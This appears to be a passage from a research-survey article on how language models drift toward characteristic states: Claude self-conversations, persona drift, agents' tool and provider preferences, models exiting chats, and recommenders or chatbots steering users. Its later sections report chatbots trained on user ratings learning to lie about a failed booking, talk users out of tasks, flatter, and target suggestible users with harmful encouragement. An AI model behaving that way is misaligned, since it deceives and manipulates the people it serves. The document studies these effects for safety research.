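The best-known attractor appears in conversations without a topic. Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and let them talk, as part of the tests described in the model's May 2025 system card. The opening prompts included "You have complete freedom", according to Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out*. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Kyle Fish of Anthropic recalls that all the conversations seemed to follow a very similar pattern when he first ran such experiments.

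In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the two copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity or similar themes, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or messages that contained only blank space. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reports that it appeared without intentional training for it.

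In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

The setup made some of this likely. Each copy knew it was talking to another AI and had nothing else to do, so the nature of AI was an obvious subject. The same state also appeared in Anthropic's automated safety tests, which is more surprising because the model had a specific task or role in them. It reached spiritual bliss within 50 turns in about 13% of those conversations. In one, where an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behavior, Claude began by planning a criminal network and ended by writing short verses about a gateless gate.

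Anthropic repeated the test for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to only a limited set of partners for cyberdefense. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of the results in that model's system card, lists these figures for 200 conversations per model:

| Claude model | Most common topic | Typical ending |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | consciousness (about 72%) | not listed |
| Opus 4 | consciousness (about 35%) | not listed |
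| Opus 4.1 | not listed | spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Haiku 4.5 | the conversation itself (about 50%) | single emojis (about 65%) |
| Opus 4.6 | performance versus sincerity (about 46%) | single emojis (57%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | not listed | single emojis (66%) |
| Mythos Preview | uncertainty (about 50%) | circular talk about being unable to stop (55%) |

The 35% for Opus 4 is much lower than the earlier 90 to 100%, probably because the later test counts the main topic of each conversation instead of any discussion of consciousness.

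Spiritual bliss disappeared starting with the 4.5 models, but the newer models' conversations still ended in characteristic ways. Copies of Mythos Preview typically discussed whether their uncertainty about themselves was genuine, sometimes wrote a poem together, and then tried to end the conversation. They thanked each other, failed to stop, and began to discuss why they couldn't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no section on such conversations.

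In tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gave the model complete freedom, and Ko and Geiping gave it one side of a policy debate. In both cases it tended to talk about the conversation itself, which suggests that the habit belongs to the model and doesn't depend much on the topic or the instructions.

### Why conversations settle

One explanation is that conversations amplify small biases. Scott Alexander, whose account Ko and Geiping summarize, suggests that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tendencies. If every reply multiplies some quality, such as warmth, by a factor k, then after n replies the original amount x₀ has become

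$$x_n=k^{n}x_0$$

If each reply multiplies the quality by a factor k of 1.1, the quality grows about 17-fold in 30 replies. If a chatbot with a k of 1.1 talks to a person with a k of 0.8, each exchange multiplies the quality by 0.88, and about 15% of it remains after 15 exchanges. This would explain why the extreme endings appear mainly when models talk to copies of themselves.

But not every bias is amplified. When Ko and Geiping's models discussed topics without assigned sides, each settled at its own level of support, and their opinions did not become steadily more extreme. The account also doesn't explain why Claude amplified spirituality while GPT-4o mini amplified compliments.

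A more specific possible explanation is that models tend to agree. Human raters often prefer replies that agree with them, and training on their ratings can make a model agreeable. When two agreeable models talk, neither raises the objections that would keep a debate going. In Ko and Geiping's debates, the average agreement score rose from 0.28 in the early turns to 0.69 in the last ones, while rebuttals became less than half as common. The replies also came to rely less on logic and evidence and more on feeling.

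This process depends on the debate partner. Models agreed less when they debated Grok 4.1 than when they debated copies of themselves, by 0.278 on a scale from −1 to 1. Agreement therefore helps explain how a debate runs out of content, but not what the models talk about afterward.

The content may come from the character that a model plays. Developers train a model to act as a helpful assistant, but that character is defined mainly by how it treats a user with a request. Two assistants without a user have little to guide them, so they may fall back on whatever their training associates with AI systems, friendly conversation or deep questions. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that models can slip out of the assistant character.

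They had three open-weight models answer questions as 275 different characters, including a lawyer, a prophet and a ghost. For each character, they averaged the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its next word. They then subtracted the average over all the characters from the average for the model's ordinary answers:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{assistant}}-\bar h_{\text{characters}}$$

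The resulting direction v is the *Assistant Axis*. Activations that lie further along it belong to more assistant-like replies. When the researchers shifted the activations far in the opposite direction, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, poetic prose. The researchers also shifted the activations of base models, which have had no assistant training, toward the assistant end, and these models then described spiritual or religious purposes less often.

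These results suggest that leaving the assistant character is linked to spiritual language, and that this link exists before assistant training. But Lu and colleagues did not test Claude or let models talk to copies of themselves. Models that left the assistant character also did not always adopt a mystical style. Qwen mostly claimed to be a human with years of work experience.

The three explanations are compatible. Two models might leave the assistant character because they have no user, settle on a shared theme because both are agreeable, and intensify it because each reply builds on the last. If training scored only single replies, it would not have rewarded the drift itself, even if raters had liked each warm and curious reply.

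### With a person in the conversation

Users normally bring requests, objections and new topics, so results from conversations between models may not apply to conversations with people. The Claude Opus 4 system card also describes an automated search by Anthropic of 250,000 conversations with real users from early testing. The search found signs of extreme happiness in 1,787 conversations. Of these, 3.87% involved philosophical exploration of consciousness, which is about 70 conversations, or roughly 0.03% of the total. The search would have missed calmer talk about consciousness, and the figures don't show who raised the subject. Even so, such exploration seems to have been rare with people, though it nearly always occurred between two copies of the model.

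Lu and colleagues studied how a user's messages affect the assistant character. Three large language models played the users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations each on coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. The models being tested stayed close to the assistant character in the coding and writing conversations, but drifted from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own awareness.

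The latest user message predicted much of a reply's position on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction) but little of the *change* since the previous reply (R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position. If so, earlier drift has little effect on later replies, and a user who asks for a checklist should reverse it.

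The calculation doesn't quite establish this. Messages in coding conversations resemble one another, as do messages about emotional problems, so part of the prediction may reflect only the difference between kinds of conversation. A more direct test would be to send the same message after two different conversation histories. The user's message also partly depends on what the model wrote earlier, so a model could still influence its own position through the user.

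Lu and colleagues found that drift in these conversations also took the models away from their most familiar role, that of an assistant. Post-training is largely practice in that role, and requests for code or editing kept the models in it. A model that sought familiar situations would presumably try instead to turn an emotional conversation into a practical one, for example by offering a plan.

*Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a user and a model favor opposite values. In each of its ten scenarios, personal freedom competed with security, or concern for others competed with power. A language model played the user for ten turns. The researchers pushed the assistant toward one value, either with instructions or by editing its activations, and told the simulated user to favor the same value or the opposite one.

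They measured the result with a *probe*, a simple formula trained to estimate from a model's activations which values it is expressing. At turn t, the score is

$$A_t=z_t^{a}-z_t^{b}$$

where z^a and z^b are the estimates for the two competing values. Without any push, all three assistants favored freedom over security and concern for others over power. When only the user pushed, the assistants generally moved toward the user's side. When user and assistant pushed in opposite directions, the side that matched the assistant's original bias prevailed in 39 of 48 cases.

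This result could occur even if the assistant doesn't pull the conversation anywhere. If two opposite pushes are equally strong, they cancel, and the assistant keeps its initial bias. Liscio and colleagues would count that as a win for the side that shares the bias.

Changes during a conversation are better evidence of a pull. In one condition, both the simulated user and Llama-3.1-8B had instructions to favor power. The assistant moved toward power for three or four turns, then reversed, and by the seventh turn it favored concern for others again. An initial bias alone would not produce this reversal. But the user was also a language model and may have stopped pushing, which the probe can't rule out because it measured only the assistant. The pattern also had exceptions. Qwen3-14B did not return to its original bias in the scenarios about freedom and security, and its preference for freedom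 weakened even when nobody pushed it.

The simulated users in both studies were instructed to stay on a particular subject or side, whereas real people can change the subject, lose interest or leave. The ChatGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues collected are therefore closer to ordinary use. However, they record how often people followed a model's proposals, not whether those proposals led to the model's favorite subjects. To measure a pull toward a model's habits in real chats, researchers would need to record who introduced each new topic and compare those topics with the ones the same model chooses in self-play. They would need to study separately whether such conversations also change users' opinions.

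### Performance and aims

The models in self-play reached characteristic endings, but neither Ko and Geiping nor Anthropic measured whether the models performed better once they got there. Success would be hard to define, since a debate about zoos has no correct answer and some of the conversations had no task. By most standards, the late replies were worse. In Ko and Geiping's debates, Nemotron and models from OpenAI and Google were repeating much of the previous turn's wording by the end. In Anthropic's safety tests, a model that had begun to write spiritual verse had stopped doing its assigned task.

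Lu and colleagues have the most direct evidence about performance. They asked Qwen 3 32B to play a character, then asked it a harmful question. The further its first reply was from the assistant character, the more often it answered the question harmfully, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The type of character also mattered, as "demon" gave more harmful answers than "angel" even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

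The researchers then limited how far the models could drift. *Activation capping* changes the activations h whenever their position along the axis falls below a threshold τ:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min\big(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0\big)$$

The last factor is zero when the position is above τ, so the formula changes only positions below τ, which it raises to τ. With the best settings, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a harmful character, without lowering overall scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. This result supports the view that drift contributes to harmful answers, which the correlations alone could not establish. For these models, at least, drift can lead to a state their developers would consider unfavorable.

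A scoring model trained on human ratings might still give a high reward to each grateful, enthusiastic reply at the end of a self-play conversation, even as the conversation becomes useless. Researchers with access to such a model could check this by scoring every turn.

A model's own description of an attractor doesn't show that it was trying to reach it. When Anthropic showed Claude Opus 4 transcripts of the spiritual conversations, the model described them as positive, joyous states, assuming it has experiences. But it might describe many other pleasant conversations the same way. When the copies could end their conversation at any time, they usually did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual stage began. If they had been trying to reach spiritual bliss, they would probably have kept going.

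## Do language-model agents choose familiar tools and leave unwelcome conversations?

It is easier to study whether agents seek out situations they handle well in coding than in a debate about zoos, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. A coding agent's early choices also affect its later work. If it starts a project in Python, it will deal with Python bugs for the rest of the task. If it adds an outside payment service, it will have to work with that service's accounts, documentation and error messages.

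An agent might favor Python because its training data contain a lot of Python, because Python suits its instructions or the existing project, or because its own Python programs succeed more often. The last is the only case in which the agent chooses a state because it is favorable. The explanations are hard to separate because models usually do best with the tools that are most common in their training data.

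### Python by default

Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, tested eight older models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2. Each model used Python for 90 to 97% of the short programming problems that named no language.

The researchers then chose five projects for which Python is usually a poor fit, because it runs slowly and handles parallel work inefficiently. Each model wrote the starting code for each project 100 times. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, or 58%. Rust, which programmers often choose for fast programs that must not corrupt memory, never appeared. For a trading platform that has to react very quickly, Python was the most common choice for seven of the eight models, and Java for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The preference for Python was not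 absolute, since Qwen 2.5 Coder, which always wrote the trading platform in Python, always used C for a system-level program.

The models also relied on a small set of established libraries (packages of ready-made code). Across 525 Python problems, each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries. NumPy, a numerical library, appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 problems whose reference solutions did not use it. The prompt told the models to use an outside library, which may have encouraged this reliance on familiar ones, but looser wordings produced similar preferences.

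When Twist and colleagues asked models which languages would best suit each project, the top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only 7 of 40 cases. The mismatch may reflect habit overriding judgment, or the models may be choosing languages they can use more reliably. For example, a model could reasonably recommend Rust but write Python if Rust is best for an expert and the model's own Rust programs often fail. The researchers counted languages and libraries but did not test whether the programs worked, so their results fit either explanation.

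The amount of public code does not fully explain the preference either. Python did not have the most contributors on the code-sharing site GitHub until 2024, so an even sample of GitHub would contain a more balanced mix of languages than the models produced. Twist and colleagues infer that the models' developers gave Python extra weight, either in the training data or in later training. If that later training consisted mainly of Python exercises, it would have made the models better at Python and more likely to use it, without rewarding them for choosing it over another language.

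### Services from the model's own maker

Some companies that train models also sell cloud services. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested whether models favor their own company's services in 20 situations where several companies offer comparable products, such as translation, file storage and messaging. Simply counting how often models choose their own company's services would mislead, because most models pick the same popular services. For one messaging task, every model wrote code for Google's service except Amazon's models, which used Amazon's.

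The researchers therefore compared ten models whose makers have ties to one of these companies with three control models that have none. Their measure of bias is

$$\delta=\hat p_{\text{model}}-\hat p_{\text{controls}}$$

where each p̂ is the share of cases in which the code uses the services linked to the model's maker. If a Google model picks Google 60% of the time and the controls do so 45% of the time, the bias is 15 percentage points.

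Catal and colleagues measured this in single replies and in agent runs, where a model built a project of ten files. Six of the ten models had a clear bias in single replies. All seven that could also work as agents had one in the agent runs, and it was usually larger:

| Model | Bias in single replies (points) | Bias in agent runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.8 | 39.2 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 12.2 | 30.8 |
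| GPT-5.4 Mini | 7.9 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | below 0 | 16.3 |

Repeating the first choice would not produce this increase. If a model picked Google for the first file in 30% of runs and then repeated its first choice in every later file, Google's share would stay at 30%. Models may stick with an initial choice more often when it is their maker's own service, or they may choose differently from the start when asked for a whole project.

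Early choices did tend to persist. The last four files in each project had tasks unrelated to the first, so the model could have changed provider. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file, Google's average share of these later files was 90.3%. In the terms of the earlier toy case, a is low, meaning that the model seldom leaves Google's services, but this figure doesn't measure b, how often it switches to them from a competitor's. If the model used Google in 90% of later files whichever provider it used in the first, the first choice would have had no effect.

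Qwen 3.6 Plus gives better evidence of an effect. It picked Alibaba, its maker, for the first file in only 4.5% of runs, but in those runs Alibaba's share of the later files was 77.8%. However, that is only about nine runs, and staying with one provider is also sensible engineering because the project then needs one account and one set of passwords.

General popularity cannot easily explain the bias, because it should affect the controls too. But a company may train its model on its own documentation and code, or deliberately teach the model to use its products. Listing the alternatives in the prompt reduced Nova Pro's bias in agent runs from 51.0 points to 10.6, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 13.1 to 19.6. Catal and colleagues draw no conclusion about causes. They identified services from the text of the code and did not measure how well each model's code worked with each service.

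### What Claude Code installs

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands in a user's project. Edwin Ong and Alex Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, surveyed which tools it chose. They did this for Amplifying, which studies coding agents and aims some of its advice at companies that sell software tools. They collected 2,430 responses using three Claude models and four new projects. The requests were open-ended, such as "add user authentication", and none named a tool. They restored the project to its original state after each request.

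The agent made an identifiable main choice in 2,073 responses. In some categories it nearly always chose the same tool, picking GitHub Actions for automated testing and release in 94% of cases, Stripe for payments in 91% and shadcn/ui for interface components in 90%.

These are popular tools, but popularity doesn't explain all of the results. Redux, a long-established library for managing data in web applications, was never the main choice, although the agent mentioned it 23 times. Newer models also favored newer tools:

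| Tool (year of release) and purpose | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Prisma (2019), database access in JavaScript | 79% | 0% |
| Drizzle (2022), database access in JavaScript | 21% | 100% |
| Celery (2009), background jobs in Python | 100% | 0% |
| Redis (2009), temporary storage in Python | 93% | 29% |

Older tools have usually had more time to accumulate examples, so a model that chose tools by their number of examples should not abandon Prisma within one model generation. Ong and Vikati suggest that the newer models learned from more recent data. A model could also pick up programmers' current opinions of a tool, which may not match how often the tool appears in old code.

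The agent's most common choice overall was to write its own solution instead of using an existing tool, which it did in 252 cases (12%). It did so for 69% of requests for feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off, and for every login system in the Python project. Claude Code itself classified the responses, but when Ong and Vikati checked 50 of these 252 cases by hand, about 80% were home-made solutions.

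An agent that writes its own code instead of using an outside service could be steering toward a favorable state, because it can read, test and change its own code, while an outside service can fail for reasons the agent can't see. Training may have rewarded this choice if the training environments had no internet access or paid accounts, because the agent's own code would pass tests that code relying on an outside service would fail.

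But a small new project may not need an outside service, and an agent told to "add" something can write a file immediately but can't sign a contract with a supplier. Its training data also contain many tutorials that build a simple login system from scratch. Saving effort is a less likely motive, because the agent took longer when it built things itself. Requests for login systems took 245 seconds on average, compared with 32 seconds for deployment, where it nearly always used an existing service. Because the researchers reset the project after every request, the survey can't show whether building its own code made the agent's next task easier.

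### Tools the agent has never seen

In *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison reports that, in his experience, agents can now work with tools that were not in their training data, which weakens one practical reason for avoiding such tools. He gets excellent results with tools he has only just written by telling the agent to read their help text first. He finds that agents also work well in projects whose libraries are too new or too private to have been in the training data. They study the existing code, try something, test it and fix what fails.

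This is one experienced user's impression, without a count of failures, and the agent may still do slightly better with tools it knows. But it weakens the idea that current agents default to familiar tools because they can't use others. Willison distinguishes which tool an agent recommends from how well it works with a tool someone else has chosen. For example, an agent could be good at using both Prisma and Drizzle but still always pick Drizzle.

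The makers of some tools, including Prisma, now publish instruction files to teach agents how to use the tools. Opus 4.6 may therefore be able to use a tool well even if it never picked that tool in Ong and Vikati's survey.

In established projects, people have already made most of these choices, which limits how far an agent's preferences can spread. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 long-lived open-source projects before chatbots, after ChatGPT appeared, and after coding agents began contributing. Functions within the Java projects became less similar to each other, while those within the Python projects showed no significant change in similarity. The study measured how code is written rather than which tools it uses, so it doesn't contradict the results for new projects.

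### Three ways to leave a conversation

An agent can also steer its situation by leaving it. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) gave models three ways to leave a conversation and tested each one separately on the same models. In one version the model could call a tool, and in another it could write a special phrase. In the third, the researchers asked the model after each reply whether it wanted to continue, then removed the question and answer.

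All three offered a switch to a new interaction but stated that the choice would not actually affect the current conversation. Despite this, Qwen 2.5 7B sometimes called the tool repeatedly, up to 15 times, before answering the user.

Ensign and colleagues had three open-weight models continue real conversations between people and ChatGPT. The models chose to leave 0.28 to 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method. These figures are too high for two reasons. Models left more often after another model's replies than after their own, which may inflate the rates up to fourfold. In 22% of the cases where Qwen seemed to leave after a question inserted into the conversation, it had misread the question, for example as another text to translate. With both corrections, the researchers estimate rates of 0.06 to 7%.

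The rates also depended heavily on how the researchers offered the exit. Replacing "switch to a new interaction" with "end this chat" or "disconnect from this user" changed how often models left, but usually not which kinds of conversation they left. Switching between the three exit methods did change which conversations they left. The order of the options could also matter. In an extreme case, a small Hermes model left 59% of harmless conversations when the exit was listed first and 11% when it was listed second. A single exit rate is therefore weak evidence of how strongly a model prefers to leave.

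Most of the situations that models left are ones that safety training teaches them to treat with caution, such as requests for help with violence or fraud. Models also left over insults, disgusting topics, strong emotion and users who claimed to be the assistant. The inserted question mentioned feeling "disrespected, upset, uncomfortable" as possible reasons to leave, so its wording may have prompted some of these choices.

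Qwen sometimes left a conversation after a user correctly pointed out a mistake. Its stated reason was that it might otherwise keep giving inaccurate information. This comes closer to avoiding unfavorable states than other kinds of exit do, because leaving would have raised Qwen's average accuracy if its later answers really would have been worse than usual. Ensign and colleagues did not measure this, and they warn that a model's explanation of its own choice may be unreliable. Qwen may also have learned that conversations naturally end after an admission of error.

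### Leaving without refusing

After a model refuses a request, the user can try again unless the model also leaves the conversation. Refusing and leaving often occur together, but in up to 13% of the real conversations, models left without refusing anything.

The difference was larger when the researchers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to overcome a model's refusals. For two Qwen models, the rate of leaving without refusing rose from 0–2% of responses to as much as 34%. The jailbreaks could make a model comply with a request while also making it more likely to leave.

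Some of these figures are approximate. A model that calls the exit tool may write nothing else, so it is impossible to see whether it would have refused. For the tool and the special phrase, the researchers therefore measured refusals separately, without an exit, and multiplied two rates for each prompt:

$$P(\text{leaves without refusing})\approx P(\text{does not refuse})\times P(\text{leaves})$$

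If a model refuses a prompt half the time and leaves half the time, this calculation gives 25%, even if the model would have refused in every case where it left. The error matters less when a jailbreak has removed nearly all refusals, because the model would then have refused in few of the cases where it left.

Ensign and colleagues note that training did not deliberately or directly select for leaving conversations. The behavior may be a side effect of training models to avoid harmful content, which would make it unrewarded drift. In that case, a jailbreak might suppress the trained refusal without removing the underlying aversion.

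### Claude's exit

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end a chat. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), Claude may do this only when the user asks it to, or as a last resort after several attempts to redirect a harmful or abusive user have failed. Anthropic tells Claude not to leave if someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can't send new messages in the ended chat, but can immediately start another or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

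Anthropic introduced the feature mainly as a precaution in case its models have welfare, meaning interests that matter morally. It considers this possibility highly uncertain. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and tended to end harmful conversations when it could. Anthropic also reports that the model showed apparent distress when users persisted.

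Since November 12, 2026, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has also prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, a change announced in the company's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). Ending the conversation is the main way to enforce the rule, according to Sood's *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* reports that conversations can also be ended in Claude Code.

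Even a rarely used option to leave conversations can noticeably change which states a model visits, because the conversations it cuts short may be long. If 1% of conversations turn abusive and last 40 turns, while the others last 5, abusive conversations account for about 7.5% of all turns. If the model leaves each abusive conversation after 10 turns, that share falls to 2%, or somewhat more if users start again in a new chat.

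Anthropic decided when Claude may leave a conversation, so how often Claude leaves mostly reflects its instructions. The tests before release are better evidence of a preference that existed without those rules, but they concern harm and abuse, not whether Claude was likely to answer well.

### Measuring success before offering the choice

To find out whether an agent chooses what works for it, researchers would first have to measure how well it does with each option. They could have the agent attempt each of several hundred programming tasks many times in Python and many times in Rust, then give it the same tasks and let it choose the language. The tests should check speed where the task requires it, so that a slow trading platform doesn't count as a success.

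Suppose the results looked like this:

| Task | Success in Python | Success in Rust | Choice by popularity | Choice by own success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web scraper | 90% | 60% | Python | Python |
| Trading platform | 40% | 65% | Python | Rust |

The web scraper can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict Python. On the trading platform, an agent that keeps choosing Python gives up 25 percentage points, which would be good evidence of habit.

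An agent that is good at Rust might choose it only because common advice says Rust suits such projects. Giving the same task to a second agent that is bad at Rust would help to test this. If the second agent chooses Python, each agent's choice matches its own abilities.

Researchers could also vary an agent's success with a tool without changing its training data. They might write two new libraries, so that neither is familiar, and hide a fault in one. After the agent had practiced equally with both, they would see which it picked for a new task, then repeat the test with the fault in the other library. To check the effect of instructions, they could repeat the whole experiment with different system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model.

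These tests would show whether success guides the agent's choice of tools, but not whether training rewarded it for choosing that way. To test that, researchers would have to train two copies of the agent on the same tasks. One would choose its own tools, while the other would use randomly assigned tools, so that training never rewarded it for a choice. If only the first copy came to prefer the tools it succeeded with, that would be strong evidence that training had rewarded it for steering toward them.

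A similar experiment could test why models leave conversations. As in Ensign and colleagues' study, the exit would have no real effect, so researchers could continue each conversation and score the answers the model would have avoided. Suppose a model succeeds in 70% of new conversations. A model that leaves to improve its chance of success should leave a polite conversation in which its chance is 30% and stay in a rude one in which its chance is 90%. A model that leaves because of abuse would do the opposite.

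## Do systems trained on people's reactions change the people?

A chatbot that stops talking to difficult users is left with easier ones. It could get the same result by making the difficult users easier to please. If its reward comes from people's reactions, training could favor this kind of steering too.

The incentive is simplest in recommender systems, which choose the videos, articles or products that a user sees. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, model a user's engagement with an item as

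$$\hat r_t=u_t^{\top}x_t$$

where u_t is a list of numbers that describes the user's tastes at time t, and x_t describes the item. The result is high when the two match. A recommender can raise it by finding better items, or by shifting the user's tastes toward something it can match more easily. If a site has a thousand football videos and ten about chess, a chess fan who turns into a football fan will probably watch more.

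Unlike a myopic recommender, one trained by reinforcement learning on long-term engagement gets credit for that later viewing. Carroll and colleagues name YouTube and Meta among the companies that have used reinforcement learning for recommendations.

### A recommender that polarized its users

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call it *user tampering* when a recommender manipulates users' opinions to increase their long-term engagement. They built a small simulation to test whether a standard learning method would discover this strategy.

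At each of 30 steps, the recommender shows a user an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source and tries to get a click. The five simulated users range from "strong left" to "strong right". At first, the strong-left user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. When partisan users see an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media made people more partisan.

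Under this rule, showing people articles they dislike can increase total clicks. If the strong-left user sees only left-wing articles, the recommender gets 12 clicks on average. Suppose eight right-wing articles are enough to reach the 75% limit. Those eight get only 0.8 clicks on average, but the remaining 22 left-wing articles get 16.5, for a total of 17.3. A myopic recommender would never show the first right-wing article, because the user has a 10% chance of clicking on it and a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing one.

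The researchers trained a recommender with Q-learning, and it learned to polarize users. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the run testing their reactions to centrist and left-wing articles. It then showed mainly right-wing articles until about halfway through, and mainly left-wing ones after that. With right-wing users, it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped. It also used this strategy on simulated users who were not in its training.

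The most useful comparison is with the centrist user. The recommender had no discernible influence on this user's opinions and simply showed centrist articles. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, a recommender *exploits* user tampering if the same training would have produced a different policy in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. The centrist case doesn't test this directly, because it doesn't involve a separately trained recommender, but the difference in treatment strongly suggests that the recommender showed partisans articles they disliked because of how those articles affected them.

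A much cruder recommender earned a similar reward. It picked articles at random for the first third of the run, then stayed with whichever source had done best. Training therefore led the recommender to polarize users even though this brought little advantage over the cruder method. But about a third of the random articles came from the opposing side, so the cruder recommender also polarized users a little by accident, and some of its reward may have come from that.

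### From simulated users to real ones

Carroll and colleagues simulated a different reason for a recommender to influence people. They represented each simulated user's tastes as a direction on a circle. All the users start with similar tastes, and the researchers made them choose less randomly when their tastes lay in either of two other regions. Predictable users are easier to engage, so a recommender gains by shifting users' tastes into those regions.

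A recommender trained for long-term engagement moved users' tastes far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. A myopic recommender, trained only for immediate engagement, had a weaker effect of the same kind. Its training did not reward it for making people more predictable, so its influence was a side effect. Only the difference between the two recommenders' effects is therefore evidence of steering that training rewarded.

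In both simulations, the researchers set the rules so that the system would benefit from influencing users. The results show that ordinary training can find this strategy, but not how often it would benefit systems on real platforms. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". A direct test, which outsiders can rarely run, would randomly assign users to recommenders trained with or without reward for later engagement, then compare how the users' tastes changed.

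### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied the same incentive in chatbots. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on its highest- and lowest-rated replies, then collected new conversations.

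Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds:

| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | Replies that did not mention the error | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
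| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

Not all of this involves changing the user. The conversations about personal problems and politics lasted a single turn, so the chatbot learned to tell people what they already wanted to hear. That can do serious harm, but any later effect on the person did not improve the chatbot's ratings. The advice setting comes closer to changing the user, because the users were undecided and the chatbot's first reply influenced what they did, which affected their later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

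The booking task is a clear case of steering toward a favorable state. The tool always failed, so the chatbot could not do what the user asked. The chatbot sometimes asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in that weather. A user who gives up the trip no longer needs the tool, and the conversation moves on to something the chatbot can handle.

In these first experiments, all users rewarded the bad behavior. The researchers then changed the conversations about personal problems so that only 2% of users rewarded it. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from background information and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving the others appropriate advice. It could still do this when the background information did not describe them as gullible.

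A made-up example shows why training favors this. Suppose sound advice earns a thumbs-up from 70% of ordinary users and 20% of the suggestible ones, while encouragement earns one from 10% and 90%. If 2% of users are suggestible, the results are:

| Policy | Average share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 69.0% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Encouragement only for suggestible users | 70.4% |

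Treating everyone badly would sharply lower the score, but treating only targeted people badly raises it slightly. An evaluator who looks only at the average might therefore see a small improvement.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in general safety data, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behavior, although it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement) and toxicity. They also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

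These experiments date from 2024, and their largest model, a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, is small by current standards. Harmful behavior increased in the Gemma 2 models as well as in Llama. Training over up to ten steps was unstable and didn't significantly increase harm compared with training over one or two. The study therefore doesn't show a chatbot gradually changing someone over a long conversation. It also had no real users, though Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback led models to mislead the people rating them.

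### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company finished the rollout on April 25 and began to reverse it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

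Some expert testers had felt that something about the update was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update based on those users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision.

The episode is evidence from a real product that user ratings can push a model toward pleasing people. This evidence is weaker than an experiment because OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment. The episode also doesn't show that GPT-4o learned to change its users. OpenAI describes training that scores single responses, which wouldn't reward the model for making someone easier to flatter the next day.

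Choosing between versions of a model could still favor such an effect, as copying the best scorers did with Krueger and colleagues' myopic learners. OpenAI compares candidate models partly on how people use them, so a version that made users more dependent might look better if the comparison lasted long enough.

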